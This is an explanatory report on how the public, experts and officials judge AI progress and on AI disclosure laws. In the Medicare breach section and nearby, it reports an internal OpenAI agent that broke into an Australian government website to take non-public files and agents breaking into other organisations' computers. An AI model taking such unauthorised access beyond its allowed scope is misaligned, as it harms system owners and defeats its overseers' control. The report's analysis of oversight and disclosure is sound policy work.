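In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the public expected slower AI progress than experts did but was less optimistic about the results. Forty-two percent of the public expected AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. About two-thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming personal relationships. People can therefore fear AI without expecting rapid progress, and a politician would be wrong to take the public's anxiety as a sign that voters expect superhuman AI soon.

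Other results are better evidence of ignorance, but they concern how AI works rather than how fast it is improving. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. It asked whether chatbots work by prediction, by a predefined set of rules, or by a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Even with a reward for correct answers, only 24% chose prediction, the correct answer. Random guessing would have produced about 33%, so many people held a mistaken belief rather than guessing.

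Most respondents in the same survey also overestimated how many industrial robots their country had. People can therefore overestimate current automation and still expect future AI to arrive later than experts do.

Experts may misjudge the public as well. Yam told Wiblin that nearly 80% of Pew's experts thought people in the US interacted with AI at least several times a day. Only 27% of US adults said they did. But the experts may be partly right, since people don't always notice the AI in a search engine or a spam filter.

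### Where do these beliefs come from?

Many people have little direct experience of advanced AI. According to Yam, 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT by 2025, twice the share in 2023. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 48% of registered voters used AI at least monthly in December 2025, up six points in six months. But in Fox's January poll, 53% said AI had not made much difference to their lives.

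People also mostly use AI for things that do not show them how long a task it can handle. Monthly users told Fox that their most common purposes were research and learning, at 24%, and asking questions, at 15%. In Loakman and Lin's survey, more than half of the 212 members of the public used chatbots in their free time, but fewer than 30% used any AI at work or in their studies. Most of the 76 practitioners used chatbots and coding models at work. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, Reddit and similar channels, so the percentages do not describe any country's population. But they illustrate a plausible reason for the gap in LEAP, which is that a programmer can watch AI finish work that used to take an afternoon, while someone who asks it for recipes has no comparable measure of progress.

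Films seem to influence people's beliefs about AI too. Yam said a notable share of people who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Theusch also brought up *The Terminator*. These films give people an idea of what advanced AI would be like, but not of when to expect it.

It is much harder to show that any of these sources changes what people believe about pace. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by seven points to 63% in Fox's polls, while use also grew. Worry rose by 13 points among voters under 30, who were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month. Using AI may not explain this larger increase, because voters under 30 were also more likely to say in Fox's January poll that AI had helped them (45%) than harmed them (28%). Young people differ from older people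 in many other ways, including how secure their jobs are and what they see on social media. Anxiety about work could also make them use AI more, to keep up.

People who know more about AI don't seem to expect advanced AI much sooner. Fors Connolly and colleagues found almost no relationship between self-rated knowledge and most of the dates people gave. The one significant correlation was weak (0.14), and it linked higher self-rated knowledge to expecting uncontrollable superintelligence later. That correlation included only people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence at all, and people don't always judge their own knowledge well.

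The published results of these surveys do not compare forecasts by news source, social media use, or the version of AI that people had tried, so they can't show whether using old or free models makes people underestimate progress. Even a survey that made this comparison would be hard to interpret, because people who pay for AI may have been more impressed by it to begin with.

### Does new information change people's minds?

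Three large randomised experiments, which can separate cause from correlation, come close to addressing this question. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, let people experience AI first-hand. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang's study, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises, gave people different dates for AI's arrival. Battiston and colleagues' survey included an experiment in which people read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation.

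| Experiment | Participants | What the treatment groups did | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haslberger and colleagues | 1,041 working-age adults in the UK with ChatGPT accounts, July 2023 | Used ChatGPT to improve an email, judge two arguments and answer questions about a difficult text | No greater fear of losing their jobs, and more positive views of AI |
| Menon and Zhang | 2,440 US adults, March 2024 | Read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060 | More concern about job losses when the three groups were combined, but no change in policy views |
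| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 adults in the US, Germany and Italy, late 2024 | Read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement | Support for government action rose 6.7 points after the pessimistic statement, rose 4.0 after the balanced one and fell 2.6 after the optimistic one |

In an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs, though the researchers had predicted it would because people would see what it could do. People who used it were also less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. But everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, so the experiment probably measured the effect of a little extra use more than that of a first encounter. It also took place in 2023, and a model that can do half a day's work unaided might have a different effect from one that edits an email.

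Menon and Zhang's experiment is the most relevant to pace. Its abstract says that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern. The abstract is a safer guide than UC Merced's article about the study, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), which says near the beginning that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but later reports that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry.

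Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than 2026. This is possible, but a significant effect for one date and a non-significant effect for the other don't prove that the effects differ. More importantly, people barely changed their own estimates of when job losses would happen, even after reading that experts expected them within two years.

People may already know that experts expect faster progress, but discount the experts' view. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the US public to guess when each group thought AI might have conscious experiences. Among guesses that gave a year, the public's median was 2035 for researchers and 2050 for the public. Researchers thought the public would give the earlier date, with median guesses of 2040 for the public and about 2050 for researchers. This is only weak evidence about beliefs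 on AI progress, because the question was about consciousness rather than ability.

Battiston and colleagues found larger and clearer effects, but the statements people read combined predictions about AI with promises of new policies. Readers might have wanted more government action because they expected more job losses or because the promises sounded good. Survey answers can also exaggerate what people will do. Almost 43% said they intended to sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% did.

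Two other experiments suggest that more concrete information can change people's beliefs or policy preferences. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of AI doing the most common core task in their own occupation. The videos changed support for restrictions such as an automation tax, but not for redistributing income. Haslberger and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zhang in which information about automation changed people's factual beliefs but not the policies they wanted. Researchers could combine these approaches by showing people an old and a new model attempting the same task, then asking for forecasts. *Anticipating AI*, a registered experiment on how beliefs about AI progress affect what people decide to learn, was due to finish in September 2026, but its public registration contains no results.

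The three large experiments measured people's reactions during a single survey, so they can't show whether any effect lasted. LEAP has followed people for longer, but it did not give some of them different information. The public's average forecast of AI's impact, measured on the Technological Richter Scale, rose only from 7.18 to 7.25 between summer 2025 and spring 2026, much less than the experts' or superforecasters' forecasts did. Nine months of new models hardly changed the public's expectations, either because people had not heard what the models could do or because they had heard and were not persuaded.

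## What do policymakers believe, and who informs them?

Politicians and officials can learn about AI in ways the public can't. They can call a chief executive to a hearing, ask for a private briefing, or have government scientists test a model. But pollsters survey them much less often than they survey the public, and the most detailed results come from the United States.

### What do American officials expect?

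*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, including former under secretaries and retired generals. The survey described an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for its arrival was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035. The median date for the transition from an AGI-like system to superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents said this would never happen.

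Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents gave an earlier date for AGI than the AI Impacts survey (2042) and the LEAP panel (2050), though both of those dates are for a more demanding milestone. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents roughly agree with professional forecasters. However, one of the two forecasts they cite, from the forecasting site Metaculus, is for "weakly general" AI, which is easier to achieve.

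The respondents are probably not typical of Washington. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions. People who already care about AI are more likely to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it, even when offered $150. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a partner in the project, hosts a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, but the partnership could have influenced which questions it asked.

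Some summaries of the survey overstate its results. The report's foreword says that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority was 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 people, fewer than a third of the full sample. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the report's lead author telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Officials who heard this but did not read the report would have misjudged their colleagues' views, because the median respondent put the probability at 33%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

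The survey also asked what the national security community most fails to understand about AI. Respondents most often wrote that their colleagues underestimate how fast it is improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one answered. Many others complained that the government has too few technical experts and so depends on companies whose claims it cannot check. One described policymakers as poorly equipped to tell hype from technical reality. Some thought that colleagues expected too much of current systems in military equipment and too little of AI elsewhere.

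These answers are useful because they come from people who have worked in government, but they are opinions about colleagues rather than measurements of them. The question was also worded as though a gap existed, and people who saw none could skip it.

A cruder review from January 2026, which cost a few hundred dollars, tried to cover every member of Congress. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for each member's public statements about AI and GPT-4o to score how seriously each member took AGI. Claude found nothing substantial from 151 members. Only about 20 members, or 4% of Congress, appeared to take AGI seriously, and they came from both parties. Many more talked about competition with China.

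The author warns that summarising people's beliefs is subjective, that politicians often change their minds, and that the scores are noisy. Checks of many of the quotations found few errors. A bigger problem is that politicians don't say everything they believe, so the count of 20 may be too low. It may also be too high, because the scoring was generous. One of the 20 was counted for saying that AI would probably be among the most consequential technologies of the century, which someone who never expects AGI could also say.

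All of this evidence is American, and officials elsewhere may think differently. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (Brandt and Segal) reports that only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. The experts split almost evenly on whether a few developers or dozens would be able to build frontier AI. These experts study and advise governments rather than run them, so their answers are weak evidence of what ministers believe.

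### Who gets to talk to policymakers?

Public records of meetings, where they exist, show who has access to policymakers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12, and academics had one. Officials can also read academics' papers or hear from them on expert panels, so the count understates how much they learn from universities. It still suggests that officials working on the law were far more likely to hear about AI in person from a company than from an academic.

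A company's access to policymakers doesn't prove that it influences them. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about industry influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (getting policymakers to discuss some issues rather than others), thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned companies' influence over academics, and nine mentioned the way companies manage information. The study recorded experts' impressions and did not measure what any politician believed before or after meeting a company.

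The best-known American attempt to educate legislators about AI was a series of nine closed forums that Senate leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held in late 2023. The first included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, as well as union leaders, civil rights groups and academic critics of the industry. In May 2024, the senators published a plan for AI policy that recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI. Within a week, a coalition of advocacy groups published a rival report, in which they described the plan as the product of a closed-door, lobbying-heavy process that served companies' interest in delay, according to Axios' *'Shadow' AI report released* (2024).

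Little legislation followed the forums. In November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper complained that Congress had not made enough progress since then, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports. The lack of legislation fits the coalition's accusation, but Congress is slow on most subjects and has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies. The forums could therefore have taught senators a lot about AI without producing a law.

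Legislators also react to company announcements that nobody outside the company has fully checked. On 16 April 2026 a House subcommittee invited AI executives, academics and companies that use AI to an informal discussion. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), which Rep. Dave Min's office posted, reports that the conversation turned to the end of the world. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Many members were worried about Anthropic's recent announcement that it was limiting access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities.

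The answers he got were calmer than the question. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members he didn't think AI would kill them, but said the government should seriously fund safety research. Others warned about losing ground on national security or urged members to regulate companies rather than trust them. Members heard several points of view, but a company had strongly influenced what they worried about that day.

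Companies also promote AI's potential economic benefits to governments. In mid-2025 a large OpenAI delegation visited Australia to promote OpenAI's *AI in Australia* (2025), which compares AI to electricity. Capital Brief reports that the document cited research claiming AI could "unlock" A$115 billion a year for the country by 2030, and that its recommendations included tax breaks. OpenAI's regional policy chief presented the case at a closed event in Sydney. A minister who read only this document would learn a lot about how AI might help the economy but nothing about the threat it might pose to government websites.

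### Academic advisers and company employees

Academics also inform governments through their own channels. The most ambitious example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal leads with about 100 experts and the backing of some 30 countries. It reviews published evidence for officials who have no time to read the research themselves. Its findings are delayed because the research takes time to appear and the experts then need time to agree on a text.

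The writers finished the first full edition in early December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done much better than earlier models on tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. The report had nearly gone out of date before publication, but Bengio added a note about o3 within weeks, in time for its release in January 2025. Later that year, his team began issuing short updates between editions. The academics who wrote the report also warned that AI could advance very quickly, so the advice governments get from academics isn't always cautious.

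AI company employees sometimes appeal to policymakers directly instead of going through their employers. In summer 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development if necessary. An open letter gives politicians a rough idea of how many insiders are worried, which a briefing from the chief executive does not. But it doesn't include the test results that worried them or any information about colleagues who refused to sign.

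Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September may have had more effect than the letter. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reports that President Trump made a series of policy changes after Coxon left with a public warning. The timing suggests a link, but OpenAI's agents had also broken into other organisations' computers that summer, and several chief executives were calling for oversight in the same weeks, so nobody outside the White House can say which of these the president was responding to.

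### What if officials ask a chatbot?

A growing number of policymakers get information from AI. Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that 27% said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Respondents cited AI about as often as experts or web searches. Six in ten used AI at least daily, most commonly for background research. Daily use was more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%), and 13% of Democrats avoided AI entirely, compared with 5% of Republicans.

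The question was about any topic, such as farm subsidies or Ukraine, so the 27% figure does not measure how many learn about AI progress from a chatbot. Those who do may get outdated information. A chatbot that doesn't search the web can draw only on its training data, and may describe a model released before its training ended as the newest available. One that does search may find academic papers about even older models. But an official who gives a current model a hard task every day has better evidence of what AI can do than one who only reads about it.

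Conversations with chatbots also leave few public records. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) describes a letter in which two senior House Democrats asked the White House to preserve its official exchanges with Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In a December 2025 meeting with Musk, Trump had reportedly asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured their president. Grok reportedly answered that many would welcome his downfall, and US forces seized him weeks later. No evidence has emerged that the chatbot's answer decided anything, but a historian studying what advice the president received would need that conversation as much as any memo.

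### How long did Australia wait to hear about the Medicare breach?

It is usually impossible to measure how long a government takes to learn of an event inside a company. A breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, is an exception because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from these documents.

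Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a health research agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics website and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

| Period, Australian time | Length | Who knew |
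|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody, until OpenAI found the breach in a review of old agent runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from 11 September, a growing number of Australian officials |

OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and much of the press said 84 because they counted from 18 June, the breach's date in the United States, to 10 September, the email's date in Australia.

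OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. It arrived at 2.42 am, and staff found it nearly 36 hours later during a daily check. After a weekend, they confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real, rated its impact as low, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the website offline. The responsible minister's advisers were briefed on 17 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September. One of the minister's staff had suggested contacting the institute because "we will get asked when they were advised".

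OpenAI had easier ways to reach the government. In a 2025 email with the subject line "Confidential briefing", which Australia's industry department has released (DISR, 2026), OpenAI told an official that it was about to open an Australian office and invited the minister to comment. An innocent explanation for the different channels is that security researchers normally report weaknesses to a dedicated inbox, while policy staff handle announcements. But an agent breaking into a government website was more than an ordinary software weakness, and OpenAI's policy staff already knew which officials to contact.

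Altman met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in September, according to a *Guardian* report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post compiling other outlets' reporting. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, though Altman may not have known about it. According to the same post, OpenAI said it delayed reporting the breach because it wanted to finish investigating and send a full account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Albanese said Altman had admitted the company's procedures were not good enough.

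The delay probably did more harm to security than to ministers' general understanding of AI. They could have read in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but they didn't know that something similar had happened to them. The breach then became an argument for the AI safety law that the government plans to introduce in 2027. If the government had known in June, it could have started that discussion three months earlier.

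### What do governments keep to themselves?

Governments can withhold information too. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the rules for these voluntary reviews by 1 August but did not publish them. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that on 3 August five Democratic senators complained about a "black-box" process for limiting access to new models.

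For more than a month, some of the companies under review knew more about the White House's framework for reviewing frontier AI models than senators did. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed the framework to a selected group of technology companies in August and generally left out smaller developers and those that release their models openly. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for it to be published. It was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

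The US government has also stopped publishing its own tests of AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests models before release and used to publish its assessments. According to sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told the center in June to stop publishing while they put Trump's order into effect. The center continued to test models internally. White House officials had earlier told it to take down an announcement of work with Microsoft, Google and Musk's AI company.

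In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior staff at the US government's AI testing centre would move to the White House. The following month two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had a new name, no permanent leader, and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

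Secrecy is easier to defend for some of this information than for the rest. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, and what evaluators learn from a company often includes trade secrets. The rules for deciding which models to review are less sensitive. Hackers would learn very little from them, but publishing them would let Congress and smaller companies see what the government considers dangerous.

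Officials inside the administration may be better informed than before, because test results now reach the White House more directly. But everyone else has lost one of the few accounts of new models that came from neither a company nor a university. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI was among the companies that argued for preserving the centre's power. A company benefits when a government body confirms that its model is safe or as capable as the company claims.

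### What can one adviser do?

The classic example of a government relying on one person's view of AI is Britain's Lighthill report. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked Sir James Lighthill to assess the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, and he had never worked on AI. In his 1973 report, he approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but found that research on general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the two, had achieved little.

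Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program choosing among ten actions at each step has 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. Methods that solved toy problems therefore failed on real ones. The council cut its support, and British AI research shrank to a few universities. It recovered only in the 1980s, when the government became alarmed by Japan's plans for advanced computers and started spending again.

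The council asked only Lighthill for a verdict, though it printed other scientists' replies with his report, and the BBC broadcast a debate in which three AI researchers argued with him. The historian Jon Agar has since shown that the council steered Lighthill early on, and that his conclusions reflected a lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. A government with a single adviser, whether a scientist or a chief executive, can't easily tell if a conclusion comes from the evidence, the adviser's tastes or the government's own choice of adviser.

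The comparison with today fails in two ways. British AI researchers in 1973 depended on public money, so their work could stop if the council lost confidence in it. If a government lost faith in AI now, companies could still spend their own money on it. Lighthill could also read nearly everything that mattered, because the laboratories he was judging published their results. An equally distinguished professor today could read every published paper and still know nothing about the best unreleased model.

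Lighthill was partly right. The combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle for the methods of his time, and some researchers had made promises they couldn't keep. His judgement became outdated because later researchers found better methods and had much faster computers. Officials who read a sound study of an old model have a similar problem, because its findings may not apply to newer models.

### Do companies raise expectations, or do academics lower them?

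Critics of the industry say that companies make policymakers expect too much of AI, while others say that cautious or outdated academic research makes them expect too little. Both could be right, because the complaints are partly about different beliefs. A general might believe a salesman who says today's model is reliable enough to plan a battle, yet have no idea how good next year's model will be. Some of the national security specialists described almost exactly this combination.

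The claim that companies inflate expectations has some support. Companies have most of the meetings with officials, at least in Brussels, and several of the specialists said that officials could not check what companies told them. One accused companies of manipulating the definitions of AGI and superintelligence to attract investment. But the claim also requires that the expectations be too high, and it is too early to tell, since the specialists' median date for AGI is 2032. Experts who predicted benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026 guessed too low more often than too high.

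Company leaders also don't always get the reaction they want. The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk called for more government oversight of AI, and Trump dismissed efforts to limit it as a "conspiracy". This is weak evidence that he doubted what they said about AI's power. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he sees AI as critical to global competition and the stock market, and a president who expects AI to be enormously powerful could oppose limits for that reason. Two weeks later Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology chiefs, who might have preferred it to a law.

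There is less evidence that academic caution lowers expectations. As the earlier calculation showed, the delays in academic research could easily leave an official two years behind, and many of the specialists said that their colleagues were behind. But the specialists attributed this to habit, slow institutions and a shortage of technical staff, and professors do not appear as a cause in any of the published findings. Academics had only one of the 97 Commission meetings, so any effect they had would have come mostly through their writing.

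Academics don't all give policymakers the same view of AI progress either. Some of the best-known warnings about very powerful AI have come from Bengio and from Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor who left Google in 2023. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies, has cited Hinton as a reason to take the risk of human extinction seriously. A legislator who listened only to Bengio and Hinton would probably expect faster progress than one who read only OpenAI's plan for the Australian economy.

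## Which disclosure and access rules would narrow the gap?

A law can make a company disclose a fact, but somebody still has to check whether it is true. Neither disclosure nor checking helps a professor whose paper describes a two-year-old model, or a newspaper reader who never learns which model the professor tested. Lawmakers have concentrated on disclosure, while auditors and outside evaluators are working on checking what companies disclose. For most of the remaining problems, there are only proposals.

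### What do the disclosure laws require?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's required safety frameworks and model reports as identical to California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in Illinois. In California and New York, the rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules from 10²⁵ operations.

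| Rule | What large developers must report | To whom, and when | Unreleased models | Who checks | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Technical documentation, a summary of training data, serious incidents; companies that sign the code also report on risks | Training summary to the public; the rest to the EU's AI Office, with incidents "without undue delay" | Partly: notice within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, but most duties start when the model goes on the market | The European Commission can demand information, test models and impose fines | Yes, since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026; the code is voluntary |
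| California SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, critical safety incidents | Framework and model reports to the public, the latter by release; incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No compulsory audit; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same publications; incidents to a new state office within 72 hours | The same, but the office must agree to any other schedule | The new office; no compulsory audit | No, from 1 January 2027 |
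| Illinois SB 315 | The same kinds of document | The same kinds of publication; incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours | Regular summaries to the emergency agency | An independent auditor every year from 2028; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No, from 1 January 2027 |

The California details come from the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The New York details come from New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois details come from Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), LegiScan's *IL SB0315* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

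The state laws are mainly about danger. In California, a large developer's public report on a new model must give its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and summarize the company's tests for catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to include the model's size, training data, computing power or scores on ordinary benchmarks. A system card that contains the required information is enough. The law doesn't say how detailed the summaries must be, so a company could probably comply and still leave out much of what Reed and colleagues wanted to know about tests for chemical and biological weapons. The EU's public summary of training data is more useful for filling the gap on that topic, where companies scored worse than on any other in the Transparency Index.

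Unreleased models mostly stay out of public view. California requires a company to publish a report when it "deploys" a model, meaning it makes the model available for others to use. Publishing hundreds of mathematics papers written by an internal model does not count as deployment. The company must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model internally, but the summary is confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. A model that is very good at mathematics and not especially dangerous could therefore exist for a year without appearing in any public report.

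It is too early to say whether SB 53 has changed what companies disclose, let alone what people believe. When California's legislature passed the law, it noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a framework on a company's website today is not evidence that the law worked. The state's first public summary of incidents isn't due until 2027. A fair test would score whether companies disclosed the same facts before and after January 2026, and would include some developers too small to be subject to the law's main duties.

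The fines may not be enough to make companies comply either. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Bad publicity from a lawsuit might matter more.

### Would these laws have revealed the Medicare breach sooner?

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare website. California's deadline of 15 days after discovery would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August.

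But the breach probably wasn't a "critical safety incident" under AGORA's text of the law. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident qualifies as catastrophic. Taking files from a statistics website meets none of these conditions. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but nothing public suggests that this happened.

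The report would also have gone to California. State officials may pass such reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but the law has no provision for telling foreign governments or the victim. A rule that covered any unauthorised entry into someone else's computers, and required the company to tell the owner, would have served Australia better. But it would also produce many reports of trivial incidents, which officials would need staff to read.

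### Whom can employees tell?

Employees are often the only people who know that a company's public account is wrong. California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a substantial danger or that the company has broken the disclosure law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

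Other employees keep whatever protection California's general whistleblower law gives them. An engineer who merely thinks an unreleased model would astonish the public has no special protection under SB 53, even if the information would be important for forecasting AI progress.

The list of people an employee may tell does not include reporters or external evaluators. This became a practical problem in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators who rely on interviews would learn less from them.

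### Should companies report how much AI builds AI?

A company whose models do much of its research might improve them faster than outsiders expect. DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reported on 26 October that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted developers to disclose AI's role in building new models. The group's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), suggests how this could work. Developers would report confidentially to the federal government every quarter and whenever there was a material change. The government would assign audits to accredited private auditors, who would check developers' compliance with the wider framework.

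The numbers would be easy to misread. Suppose AI writes 90 of every 100 changes to a company's code and people review 85 of those 90. The company could truthfully say that AI does 90% of the work, or that only 5% of the work happens without a person. Neither figure shows how much faster the research is going, since something other than writing code may be limiting its speed.

MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* describes an August bill that addresses part of this problem. The bill would let federal evaluators ask for a company's estimates of work completed without human review and the methods behind them. It would also require the government's pre-release tests to measure whether a model can do AI research on its own, but companies could decline to participate in the testing.

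Anthropic's February risk report already has a section on this subject, which METR examines in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The section's conclusions relied substantially on evidence that the public cannot see, including internal tests, a survey of how staff use Anthropic's models, and monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. Compulsory reports would let officials compare several companies, provided that they all used the same measures.

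OpenAI also supports some of this. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, its June blueprint asked for standards for independent assessments that would keep policymakers informed about AI improving itself. The blueprint also called for a federal law similar to Illinois's that would override state laws on the same risks.

The public would see little under a confidential system. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want both the government and the public to have more information about automated AI research. A company could publish one overall figure and explain how it was calculated, and give officials the breakdown. Publishing the figure would reveal much less to a rival than publishing the research itself.

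### What is Congress considering?

Several federal proposals would go further than the states in some ways, but none of them is law. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models* describes a House bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, set rules for disclosing training data, computing power and a model's limitations. Companies have become especially reluctant to share this information. The bill would exempt fully open-source models. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), published in September, describes a Senate measure that would also have the FTC enforce disclosure.

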